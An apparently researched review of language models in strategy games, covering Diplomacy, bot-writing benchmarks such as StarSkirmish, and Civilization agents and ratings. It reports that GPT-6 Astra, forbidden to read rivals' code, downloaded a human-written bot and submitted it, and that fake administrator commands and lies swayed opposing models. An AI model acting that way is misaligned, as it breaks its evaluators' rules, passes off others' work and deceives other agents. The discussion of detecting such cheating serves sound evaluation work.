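Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a separate planning system, and it needed extensive training on human games. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy rather than better communication (cited in Duffy, Paech and colleagues, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2026).

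Duffy and colleagues built a scaffold that lets general models play without such training. It describes each unit's surroundings in words, lists every legal move, and keeps a private diary for each player. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, up to the game year 1925. A player's score is the last year survived plus the number of supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. Larger models generally scored higher. The game rejected 6% to 14% of orders, even though the scaffold listed the legal moves.

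The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both from 2025. With negotiation, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.79). Without negotiation, its lead was 3.1 points (p = 0.021), worth about three supply centres. The other players regarded o3 warmly even when its army was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these friendships made it less likely to take its allies' territory. That is plausible, but judging by the p-values, the change in its lead from 3.1 to 0.65 points could also be chance.

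They also compared the styles of four models and found that each had a characteristic style against similar opponents, while some changed their strategy dramatically against stronger ones. This is direct evidence that some models adjust to their opponents, although a change of style is useful only if it improves the result.

Changing the prompt could alter behaviour just as much. Mistral-Small, another small model, ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time at first, but only 24.1% of the time with an aggressively worded prompt. With that prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. Devstral-Small had evidently been cautious by default rather than as a considered response to its neighbours.

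In *Age of LLM*, where players can also negotiate, the models rejected nearly every offer. They accepted one of 14 peace offers, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums. Refusing a ceasefire often makes sense, because it stops tanks but not bombs. The one agreed peace came after DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have 25 uranium, the amount needed for a launch, when it had 24. GLM 5.2 had 11 and accepted the draw. Ricci counts this as the only case of successful deterrence by message. The draw may have been a bad deal for DeepSeek, which got one point when it was one uranium short of a launch worth three.

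Opponents' messages can also sway models. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win over the other powers, all played by Mistral-Small, by a given method. They ran 20 trials of each method and counted a trial as a success if another power stopped describing Turkey as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. Each trial covered only one round of negotiation, so a power that had changed its description might still have attacked Turkey on the next turn.

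## Can a model win by writing a program that plays?

A model that writes a program to play for it avoids the delays of thinking during a match. Such programs are known as bots, and people were writing them for Brood War long before language models could. A bot can respond to every frame, unlike the models that played directly in Swerdlow's tests. At time t, the bot's orders are

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ),

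where o₁ to oₜ are its observations so far and π is the program. The model chooses π in advance and can't change it during the match.

Bots still have to be fast enough to meet time limits. LLM Skirmish allows one second of computing per frame, and contests between human-written bots have limits too. One of these contests counts a timeout as a loss, and its 2021 results, published by Memorial University, list 97 frame timeouts in 1,350 games for a bot called BananaBrain.

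Writing a bot tests foresight, because the model has to anticipate what opponents might do. For example, a Protoss bot's scout might find two enemy Gateways but no gas building, which suggests an early Zealot attack. If the model wrote a rule for this, the bot keeps its soldiers at home. Otherwise it may keep expanding and lose. The task also tests engineering, since a bot with a good plan can still crash or fail to find a site for a building. If the model can run practice games, it also has to work out why the bot lost and fix the fault without creating another.

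### LLM Skirmish: five rounds of revision

LLM Skirmish (February 2026) draws on Screeps, a game in which people control their units by writing JavaScript. Each side starts with one soldier, three workers and a "spawn", the building that produces units. A side wins by destroying the enemy's spawn. If both spawns are still standing after 2,000 frames, a score decides the match.

A tournament has five rounds. In each round, five models each submit a script, and every pair plays once, for 10 matches per round and 50 per tournament. From the second round on, the models can study their previous results and revise their scripts. All five work in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, and receive two example strategies.

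Wins in the last round wouldn't show whether a model had improved, because its opponents had revised their scripts too. To compare early and late scripts against the same opponents, the organisers also simulated 7,750 matches between all 125 scripts from five tournaments.

| Model | Won–lost in the tournaments | Change in simulated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85–15 | +20% from round 1 to round 5 |
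| GPT 5.2 | 68–32 | +7% from round 1 to round 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39–61 | +6% from round 1 to round 5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 32–68 | +16% from round 1 to round 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26–74 | From 70% in round 1 to an average of 15% in rounds 2 to 5 |

The gains of GPT 5.2 and Grok could easily be chance, since each round's figure averages only five scripts per model, and the scripts' win rates varied widely. Grok's ranged from 6.5% to 75%. One of GPT 5.2's second-round scripts won 89% of its simulated matches, but a fifth-round script with 39 helper functions ranked in the bottom tenth of all scripts.

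Claude's first scripts focused too much on the economy, which left them vulnerable to GPT 5.2, but Claude was dominant by the second round. The tactic it used most was to have ranged soldiers shoot while backing away.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the best first-round scripts. They were about a quarter as long as those of Claude and GPT 5.2, and they simply built cheap fighters and rushed. Its later scripts did worse. Before writing them, Gemini loaded more of the previous results into its context (the text a model has in front of it) than any other model. LLM Skirmish suggests that the cause may be "context rot", the tendency of a model to get worse as its context fills up, but doesn't rule out that OpenCode suited Gemini badly. Better opponents can't explain the drop, because all the scripts faced the same opponents in the simulation. If Gemini had resubmitted its first script every time, it would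 probably have finished near GPT 5.2 instead of last.

All the opponents in these tournaments were other models' scripts, so the standings don't show how good any of the scripts were by human standards.

### StarSkirmish: one hour to write a Brood War bot

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) adds human-written opponents. Version 0.1 appeared on 26 September and version 0.2 on 15 October. In both, a model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++, during which it can compile the bot, play practice games and read records of them. In version 0.2, it starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demo bots, and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. Whatever is in the folder when the hour ends is the final bot, so a model that runs out of time during a rewrite may be left without a working bot.

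The practice opponents come in five tiers. The lowest has the three demo bots, and the next two have three mid-ranked human-written bots each. The fourth has BananaBrain and Locutus, and the top tier has Stardust, which PurpleWave joined in version 0.2. In the 2021 contest, Stardust won 1,291 of its 1,350 games, and BananaBrain won 1,076. Stardust also took a lot of work to build, and its GitHub page lists 2,123 saved revisions.

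StarSkirmish simplifies the game by making every match Protoss against Protoss and using only three maps. Each map has two starting positions, so a bot knows from the first frame where its enemy is. McPheeters acknowledges that tournaments between human-written bots are significantly harder.

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, with five bots each | 9, with five bots each |
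| Scaffold | The same one for every model | Each lab's own coding tool |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest each model offers |
| Opponents in scored games | Every other bot, including those by models | 10 human-written bots and 3 demo bots |
| Games against each opponent | 6 | 18 |
| Score | Based on Elo ratings | Plain win rate |

In version 0.1, a model's score depends on R, the average Elo rating of its five bots. G(R) is the share of games that a bot with this rating should win, averaged over 12 reference bots, and the score is

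100 × (G(R) − G(weakest)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest)),

where "weakest" stands for the rating of the weakest demo bot. GPT-6 Astra scored 51 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50, according to Life.ru's *ИИ поймали на читерстве на турнире по StarCraft*. This doesn't mean that they beat Stardust half the time, only that their expected win rate against the reference bots was about halfway between the weakest demo bot's and Stardust's. GPT-6 Sol was third, and these three were clearly ahead of the other seven models.

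In version 0.2, GPT-6 Astra came first by a clear margin. GPT-6.1 Sol came second and cost just over a tenth as much per run. Next were Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, nearly tied with scores between 37 and 39. The other four were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Wonder Full, which came seventh.

Even Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 of 270. That corresponds to a gap of roughly 450 Elo points. An hour is far less time than went into those bots, so the result doesn't show how well Astra could do with a week.

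Claude Opus 5.5 was level with Astra in September and well behind it in October. The new scaffold may have helped Astra more, but the reasoning effort, the opponents and the scoring changed too.

The fixed roster in version 0.2 makes it easy to compare new models with old ones, since nobody has to replay the earlier games. But the 13 bots in the scored games are the same 13 that the models can practise against, so a model can do well by fitting its bot to these particular opponents. Version 0.1 also included games against other models' bots, which no model had seen during its hour.

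### Practice, luck and general ability

McPheeters found that the number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest bots best predicted its score in version 0.2. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never did. Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker opponents.

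This may mean that a model learns more from losing to a strong bot than from beating a weak one. But the seven also make up more than half of the opponents in the scored games, so practising against them prepares a model directly for the test. Better models might also choose harder practice and write better bots without the practice being the cause. Data from only nine models can't settle this. An experiment could settle it by making a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Luna, spend its hour on the strongest opponents.

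The same model can also write a much better bot on one attempt than on another. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each bot played 234 games, and luck alone would typically spread five equally good bots over 5 to 7 points. Luck may therefore explain most of the gap for Astra and Opus, but Gemini's bots certainly differed in quality. With only one attempt, Gemini could have placed well above or well below the two Claude models it tied with.

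StarSkirmish scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability on which Astra only tied for fourth among the nine models. They also no longer tracked scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark that had agreed closely with version 0.1. They still tracked scores on Vals IOI, which consists of olympiad programming problems in C++, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks. McPheeters suggests that labs may be tuning their models for the most widely reported benchmarks.

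That is possible, but with only nine models, the correlation of 0.26 is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. A simpler explanation is that StarSkirmish measures engineering at least as much as strategy, which fits its closer match with two coding tests.

### The Hillclimb incident

Comparing models by scores like these assumes that each model wrote its own bot. That assumption failed in StarSkirmish: Hillclimb, a longer contest in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 improve their bots as they advance through five tiers of opponents. The contest has no one-hour limit, according to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*. The models could practise against established bots but were explicitly forbidden to read their source code, as Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment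 und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*.

On 2 October 2026, Astra was struggling against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto when it downloaded Stardust's source code and used it for its own entry. McPheeters restored Astra's code to an earlier state and let it continue (Kicevski, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*).

A few hours later, McPheeters said that Astra's own bot could now beat top-tier bots, according to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026). The bot did much worse two days later. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes McPheeters asking whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000" and answering no. The opponent was probably Pluto, since McPheeters had announced a match between the two that day.

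A win rate alone isn't enough to score such a contest, because if nobody had noticed the copying, Astra would have received credit for Stardust's strength. Organisers can cut off internet access, as McPheeters did in version 0.2, and compare each entry with published bots. They also need a rule for what happens after a violation. Restoring the old files removes the copied code, but what the model read may still be in its context, so a fresh run would give a cleaner score.

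Even with downloads blocked, models may have seen strong bots in their training data, because Memorial University publishes the source code of all entries after its contest. Some borrowing is normal. Stardust uses the same map library that StarSkirmish gives the models, and a modified version of the same combat simulator. But in 2018, slightly changed copies of Locutus, an earlier bot by Stardust's author, flooded tournaments for human-written bots. Stardust's licence therefore forbids anyone to enter altered copies of it in StarCraft AI competitions without written consent.

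### Does a program written in advance show planning?

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation a player might face. By that definition, writing a bot is pure planning. A good bot can scout, choose between several builds and retreat when a fight looks lost. In contests that let bots save files between games, it can also change its opening against an opponent that has beaten it before. The model has to write all of these behaviors into the program before the match.

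However, even the best real bots don't have a good response to every situation. *Steamhammer-Stardust game* describes a match in which Steamhammer, a Zerg bot, built a hatchery (the main Zerg base building) where Stardust would normally have expanded. Stardust should have destroyed it before Steamhammer could defend it. Stardust's scout found the hatchery, but Stardust treated its own army as trapped and kept it at home. A person could have sent a few soldiers to check.

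A model may also end up with a strong bot without anticipating anything, by losing to a rush, adding a rule against rushes and trying again. To measure foresight separately, organisers could score the first working version of each bot, before any practice games, as well as the final version. They could also keep some opponents back for the scored games. A bot that does nearly as well against these as against its practice opponents must contain more than fixes for known opponents.

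Such a test would leave out part of planning against a live opponent, because once a match starts the model can't see that its plan is failing or think of a new one. It can make corrections only between games. JEV-Star pairs a slow planner with a fast player, and this design could test the missing part if the fast player were the model's own bot. Organisers could then run the same bot with and without the model planning during the match, and the difference in wins would measure how much that planning helped.

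## How does a language model play Civilization?

A language model can control every unit in a Civilization game or handle only diplomacy, depending on the program that connects it to the game. Four projects cover most of that range. Qi and colleagues built two agents, BaseLang and Mastaba, that play Freeciv through CivRealm by ordering individual units and cities. *Digital Player*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), presents CivAgent, which mainly conducts diplomacy in Unciv, a free remake of Civilization V. In Vox Deorum, by Chen and colleagues, a model sets the priorities of a Civilization V player. SAGA, by Jin and colleagues, also uses CivRealm and gives the model full control, but with a much larger scaffold.

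| System | Game | What the model controls | What the game's own AI does for the model's side | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseLang and Mastaba (2024) | Freeciv | Units and cities | Nothing | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| CivAgent (2025) | Unciv | Mainly diplomacy | Moves the units and runs most of the economy | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Vox Deorum (2025) | Civilization V with Vox Populi | Goals, priorities, next technology and policy, diplomatic attitudes | Moves the units, runs the cities, makes war and treaties | GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, both from 2025 |
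| SAGA (2026) | Freeciv | Units, cities, research, government and diplomacy | Nothing | Doubao-Seed-1.8 (late 2025) and GPT-4o-mini (2024) |

### CivRealm: an order for every unit

In CivRealm, each unit and city comes with a list of its legal actions and two descriptions of its surroundings. One covers the 25 nearest tiles in detail, and the other summarises an area of 15 by 15 tiles in nine blocks. Positions are relative, such as "one tile north and two east". The model chooses an action from the list, such as building a road, attacking a neighbouring tile or bribing an enemy unit.

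BaseLang gives each unit its own copy of the model with its own history. Each copy sees only the 25 nearest tiles and can search a Freeciv manual and records of earlier play before choosing an action. No copy has an overview of the empire, and BaseLang expanded slowly. Mastaba adds another copy as an advisor, which reads a national summary with the numbers of units and cities and any signs of invasion. Each turn, the advisor sends one suggestion to all the other copies, which also see a larger area of the map than in BaseLang.

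Qi and colleagues ran 50 full games with each agent, five on each of ten maps. Mastaba grew much faster than BaseLang. In the games they illustrate, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210. But Freeciv sends pirates against a player whose score passes a threshold, so Mastaba was invaded sooner, and it failed to defend itself. BaseLang sometimes survived longer because it achieved less, so survival time is a poor measure of skill in this game.

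CivRealm also has ten types of mini-game, each with 10,000 generated versions, that isolate parts of the full game. In some, the player must find a good site for a city or arrange a city's workers to finish a world wonder sooner. Others involve defending a city, fighting at sea or trading technologies. Qi and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent with a network modelled on AlphaStar's on these mini-games. The agent succeeded about 90% of the time on a few of the development tasks but struggled where rewards came late.

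The same weakness appeared in the full game. After more than two million training steps, the agent had learned to produce many units, which raised its score immediately. Founding cities would have raised the score more in the long run, but it lowers the population, and so the score, at first. The training set-up may have contributed, because each step was a single action and training episodes were 125 steps long. A player who gives one order to each of the five starting units and then ends the turn uses six steps, so 125 steps cover only about 20 turns. If training games stopped there, the agent had little chance to learn the long-term benefit of founding cities.

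The language agents, by contrast, already had general knowledge about how empires grow, but Qi and colleagues found that they couldn't tell which problem was most urgent or balance the parts of the game against each other. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same interface.

### CivAgent: diplomacy under simplified rules

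One way to reduce this workload is to let the model control only a small part of the game. Every five turns, CivAgent can choose up to three "skills", such as declaring war, seeking peace, or proposing a defence pact, a trade or a joint attack. The civilization receiving a proposal then negotiates and agrees or refuses. Other skills include choosing a technology and setting a production priority, but Unciv's rule-based AI moves the units.

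CivAgent has two planning aids. The first is a simulator that plays the game forward under the built-in AI, at about ten turns a second, with diplomatic relations held constant. The model can use it to compare, for example, forecasts with and without a declaration of war. The second is a reflection step that reviews finished games, links important decisions to what followed, and stores the lessons for later retrieval.

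Wang and colleagues changed several rules of Unciv. Conquest is the only way to win, and defence pacts and research agreements are available from the start. A player can make peace one turn after declaring war instead of ten. Each new military unit reduces its city's population by one. These changes make diplomacy central to the game, but players can no longer choose between kinds of victory.

In 50 matches of up to 250 turns, four versions of CivAgent played each other.

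| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 17.6 |
| Several reasoning steps | 18.2 |
| With the simulator | 24.9 |
| With the simulator and reflection | 39.2 |

The scores add up to almost exactly 100, so they are probably percentages of the four civilizations' combined strength, with 25 as an even share. If so, the full version did much better than the others.

Wang and colleagues did not test their versions against an outside opponent. Unciv's own AI could have taken one of the four places, or handled diplomacy for a fifth version. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether even the best version plays as well as the game did without a language model. They also invited a hundred people to an internal trial, but they report no results for people in full games.

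Two mini-games that reused CivAgent's prompts compared language models with human experts. In one, a buyer and a seller bargain for up to four rounds, and the buyer scores higher the further the price moves from the buyer's limit towards the seller's. GPT-4 scored 41 when buying from experts, while experts scored 71 when buying from GPT-4, so the experts did better in both roles.

The other mini-game tests deception. In Wang and colleagues' table, human experts did at least as well as GPT-4 at deceiving every model, although they write that GPT-4 outscored people. The test is a doubtful measure of judgement because every message is meant to be false. A listener who distrusted everything would score perfectly, but would never find an ally in a real game.

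In one logged turn, the model was playing Rome when Egypt, the most technologically advanced of the four civilizations, offered it a research agreement. The model refused because Egypt might be trying to draw Rome into a war with Greece. That may have been wise, but Rome also gave up a chance to catch up in technology, and the log doesn't show whether refusing helped more than it hurt.

### Vox Deorum: priorities for the game's AI

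Chen and colleagues gave the model a broader role than CivAgent's without making it move units. After each of its turns, the model receives a structured report on progress towards each kind of victory, the known players and cities, military strength by area, and recent events. It can then do four things:

- choose a grand strategy (culture, diplomacy, science or conquest) and supporting economic and military strategies
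- choose the next technology to research
- choose the next social policy, a lasting bonus for the empire
- adjust 26 numbers that describe its diplomatic character, such as boldness, loyalty and forgiveness

Most of these choices work by changing weights in the game's own search algorithms. If the model adopts the "LosingMoney" strategy, for instance, the game's AI becomes less likely to expand the army and more likely to construct buildings that earn money. The model can make the game's AI more or less likely to declare war or sign a treaty, but it can't do either directly.

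The study covers 2,327 complete games on a small map with four players. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set one player's strategy in 983 games, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 set it in 425, and the game's built-in AI set it in the other 919. The built-in AI always ran the other three players. Games lasted about 375 turns on average, and the first player survived about 97% of the time, whichever AI set its strategy.

Chen and colleagues report win rates as differences from the built-in AI, after adjusting for the strength of each civilization. GPT-OSS-120B won 2.7 percentage points less often and GLM-4.6 won 1.6 points less often. Neither difference is statistically significant, but "tied" slightly overstates the result. The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −6.5 to +1.2 points and −6.7 to +3.5 points, so the data don't rule out a six-point deficit. That would be substantial, since four equal players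 would each win about 25% of games.

The models changed how the games went much more than how often they won. GPT-OSS-120B spent 44 percentage points more of its time pursuing conquest than the built-in AI did. Among its victories, the share won by conquest was 31 points higher and the share won by culture was 23 points lower. GLM-4.6 was more balanced, spending moderately more time on both conquest and culture. Both models favoured the Order ideology over Freedom.

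The language models also changed strategy less often than the built-in AI, which averaged 52 changes per 100 turns, compared with 34 for GPT-OSS-120B and 14 for GLM-4.6. Fewer changes might reflect steadier planning or a failure to notice trouble. Chen and colleagues call this stubbornness and mention games in which a model that was losing a war adopted "WinningWars", a strategy for pressing an advantage, and declined faster. Part of the cause may be the model's very short memory, which holds only its last decisions and its reasons for them. In their sample log, the model had described its strategy as "executing perfectly" in its previous reason, and it repeats the phrase in its new one.

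The same executor carries out every strategy, so the tie doesn't show how good the models' strategies are. Testing a player whose priorities change at random would show how much strategy matters in this set-up. The different kinds of victory show that the model's choices affect the game, but not that those choices are good.

The approach is cheap. In an average game, GPT-OSS-120B read about 20.4 million tokens and wrote 0.56 million, and GLM-4.6 used roughly half as many. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-OSS-120B game at about $0.86, although their token counts and prices give about $0.93. They estimate that the model takes about 15 seconds per turn, during which the other players can take their turns. The reports grow with the empires, to as many as 100,000 tokens for one turn, but the answers stay about the same length, so the models did not reason for longer as the game became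 more complex.

### SAGA: full control with more help

Jin and colleagues kept CivRealm's full control and tried to organise the information better. Their scaffold begins with the map. Language models are unreliable at working out distances and directions from coordinates, so an ordinary program does it for them. Each turn, it links the player's units and cities to the things that matter to them:

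- every unit to its nearest friendly city
- nearby friendly units and cities to each other
- soldiers to visible enemy cities
- enemy units that have strayed far from their own cities to whatever they are closest to threatening

The program then turns the links into short sentences. The sentences for a group of settlers might list Rome, seven tiles to the south, and a village worth visiting, two tiles to the north-east. Each unit receives only the sentences about itself.

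The language model is first called as a planner. It starts from a brief summary of the empire and can look up details of its cities, army or technologies before it writes a plan. The plan has separate fields for city production, garrisons, civilian units, soldiers and government. Six kinds of controller then carry it out: technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units. Each controller is another call to the same model and must choose a legal action.

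The planner has two feedback loops, one within a game and one between games. During a game, the model reviews progress every six turns and, in a separate call, sets new goals with deadlines, such as three groups of settlers and two granaries within ten turns. An emergency, such as the loss of a city, triggers the same review immediately. After a game, the model writes an analysis of which decisions led to which results. Advice from the last four analyses guides the goals in the next game.

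Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other planning methods. Chain of Summarization, EpicStar and HIMA came from work on StarCraft II, and the other two were Mastaba and a Minecraft method, Optimus-2. They rebuilt all five for the same setting, with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 as the model. Each method played ten games of up to 150 turns on one map against two built-in AI players, without learning between games. The table gives averages at turn 150.

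| Method | Score | Buildings | Cities | Technologies | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 60.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 109,000 |
| Chain of Summarization | 47.8 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 149,000 |
| HIMA | 43.7 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 219,000 |
| Optimus-2 | 41.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 66,000 |
| Mastaba | 39.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 62,000 |
| EpicStar | 35.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 58,000 |

SAGA's lead in buildings is statistically significant against all five methods. Its lead in score is significant against three, but not against the Chain of Summarization (p = 0.06) or HIMA (p = 0.10). HIMA was at a disadvantage because its three advisers here were copies of the general model rather than the trained specialists used in the StarCraft II version.

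These scores compare language-model agents with each other. Jin and colleagues don't report the scores of the two built-in players, so SAGA may have been ahead of them or far behind. SAGA wrote 27% fewer tokens than the Chain of Summarization, but three other methods wrote fewer than SAGA. SAGA's planning calls read 258,000 tokens per game, more than any other method's. These counts leave out the controllers, so they can't be compared with Vox Deorum's.

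The ablation also used ten games per version.

| Version | Score | Buildings | Technologies | Military strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGA | 60.7 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 59.3 |
| Without the map description | 45.3 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 38.3 |
| Without the look-up tools | 30.9 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| Without the six-turn reviews and goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

The last row is the most informative about long-term planning. Without regular goals, the agent kept a strong army but abandoned research halfway and switched production before finishing buildings. Removing the look-up tools lowered the score even more, and SAGA then did worse than all five rival methods.

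The ablation doesn't test whether separate plans stop an emergency from crowding out long-term investment, which is one of the main ideas behind SAGA. All six methods used the same controllers, so they can't explain SAGA's lead. SAGA's planner also writes its five fields in a single reply, much like the methods that Jin and colleagues criticise for planning everything at once. Comparing SAGA with a version that has the same tools and goals but one undivided plan would show whether the separation helps.

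SAGA kept most of its advantage with a much weaker model. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 51.2 over five games, compared with 28.8 for the Chain of Summarization and 27.4 for HIMA. Its score was slightly higher than any rival's with the stronger Doubao-Seed-1.8, so in this setting a better scaffold helped at least as much as a better model.

### Five games in a row

To test learning between games, Jin and colleagues added the post-game analysis to the rival methods as well and had each method play five games in a row on the same map.

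| Method | Score in game 1 | Score in game 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 57 | 90 |
| HIMA | 31 | 81 |
| Chain of Summarization | 35 | 80 |
| EpicStar | 23 | 17 |

SAGA finished highest, but HIMA and the Chain of Summarization gained more. Some of their gain may be luck, since both began well below their averages from the earlier ten games. Scores vary a lot from game to game, and with only one series per method, it is hard to tell learning from chance.

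SAGA also did better in its fifth game than in its first on each of four maps. Jin and colleagues conclude that the lessons transfer to different maps. But if each series stayed on one map, as in the main test, the agent may have learned where that map's good land and dangers were. Testing advice from one map on a new one would show whether the lessons transfer.

To benefit from good advice, a model must also be able to follow it. On a map with little usable land, SAGA with GPT-4o-mini scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35 in successive games. The model kept building too many soldiers and neglecting technology, even though the analyses correctly identified both mistakes.

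### One decision through two interfaces

Suppose that on turn 80 a neighbour with whom the player has no treaty gathers six Horsemen near a border town. The player is halfway through building a library in the town and is also building a granary in the capital. A good player would defend the town without stopping development everywhere else.

In SAGA, the map description gives no threat warning while the Horsemen stay close to their own cities. Once they move out, it names the nearest friendly unit or city and the direction of the danger. When they come within four tiles of the town, an emergency review starts:

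1. The model reviews its recent progress and sets new goals.
2. The planner looks up the army and finds two Phalanxes (defensive infantry) near the capital.
3. It orders them to the town, tells the town to build walls, and leaves the granary alone.
4. The town's controller normally finishes what it has started, but its instructions allow a switch in an emergency, so it stops work on the library.
5. Each Phalanx's controller picks a legal move towards the town.

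The response can be precise, but the emergency review also renews the research and diplomacy goals, so the separate fields protect the long-term plan from a sudden threat less than they appear to.

In Vox Deorum, the model's military report includes the Horsemen if they are in view, and the game's estimate of which side is stronger in the area. The model might adopt "WarMobilization", which favours military production and halts wonders, growth and culture. It could also make its diplomatic character less warlike and choose a military technology to research next. It cannot send soldiers to the town or order walls there, and the mobilisation applies to the whole empire, so the capital may stop work on the granary too.

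The game's AI then decides which soldiers to train and where to put them. If the town falls, the cause could be the model's priorities or the game AI's handling of the soldiers.

### Hearts of Iron, Europa Universalis and Stellaris

Hearts of Iron, Europa Universalis and Stellaris would test other kinds of long-term planning. Hearts of Iron is about the Second World War, Europa Universalis covers several centuries of diplomacy and war, and Stellaris is about running an empire in space. In a preliminary review in December 2025, Chen and colleagues found only two earlier papers that used language models in 4X or grand strategy games, *CivRealm* and *Digital Player*. The two later benchmarks called CivBench also use the Civilization series, one Civilization V and the other Civilization VI. A benchmark for one of the other three series may have appeared since that review. Hearts of Iron would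 be especially useful for studying sustained conflict, because the game is mainly about industry, supply and the movement of whole fronts.

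## How can strength be measured when one game takes hundreds of turns?

A full game of Civilization takes hundreds of turns but ends in a single win or loss, so each game gives little evidence of strength for what it costs. Andrews and colleagues report that one game of the Civilization VI CivBench costs $31 to $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours. Their 23 games produced too few wins to separate the models. In a game with eight equal players, each should win 12.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling such a player from one who wins 20% of the time, a researcher would need about 380 games with each. For each model, that would cost $12,000 to $87,000 at Civilization VI prices and take one to four months of continuous play on one computer.

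The in-game score can mislead as a measure of strength, although the game updates it every turn and it can be read without waiting for the end. It counts what a player has now, and good investments often reduce that before they increase it. Freeciv, for example, computes the score from quantities such as citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. Two projects in 2026 measured how misleading the score is and trained replacements for it. One estimates each player's chance of winning from the state of the game, and the other replays saved games to find out how they end.

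### From turns to ratings in Civilization V

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, rate Civilization V players by how strong their positions were throughout the game as well as by who won. This benchmark, published in April, shares only its name with the Civilization VI one. It runs on Vox Deorum, the system by Chen and colleagues in which a model sets the strategy and the game's own AI carries it out. Each game has eight players, and the rating takes five steps:

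1. Each turn, the software records 23 facts about every player, such as the number of technologies by which the player trails the leader, and the player's share of all cities, gold income and military strength.
2. An estimator, trained on finished games, predicts from one turn's records who will win. It gives each player i a utility uᵢ and converts the eight utilities into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).
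3. The software averages each player's probabilities over the game. Each turn's weight is the fraction of the game that has passed, so late turns count for more.
4. It divides each average by that of the strongest player, which gives a standing within the game. If someone else won, it corrects the standings to agree with the result. A regression then removes the advantage of having a strong civilization.
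5. It fits Elo ratings to the standings. One eight-player game gives 28 pairs of players to compare, where a win or loss gives a single result.

An invented game with three players and three recorded turns shows how steps 3 and 4 work.

| Player | Turn 100 (weight 1/3) | Turn 200 (weight 2/3) | Turn 300 (weight 1) | Weighted average | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 35% | 44% | 1.00 |
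| B | 10% | 20% | 55% | 36% | 0.81 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.45 |

If player B wins by finishing its spaceship on turn 300, but player A was the strongest over the whole game, the software has to correct the standings in B's favour.

Chen and colleagues had to make this correction in 146 of 551 games (26.5%). The 551 include 194 games that the built-in AI played against itself and 50 with a deliberately weakened player. Leaving the correction out didn't change the order of the ten highest-rated players. Still, because so many games needed it, a rating mostly reflects average strength over the game rather than the ability to win. A player who deliberately stays small until a late science victory may plan very well and still get a modest rating.

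The 28 comparisons also aren't independent. A player who loses its capital early will probably rank below all seven others, so a single event can determine seven of the comparisons.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

Chen and colleagues trained several estimators and compared them with one that used only the in-game score. They then checked the results in three ways.

**Predictive validity** is how well the estimates predict the winner. Chen and colleagues tested each estimator on games left out of its training. The best one, a small neural network that compares all eight players with each other, had an AUC of 0.865, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen eventual winner a higher probability of winning than a randomly chosen loser. The in-game score alone reached 0.825, but it worked well only for games that ended in conquest, because players who win by science, culture or diplomacy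 often don't lead on score. When the researchers split the data into games with and without language models, the network's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.844.

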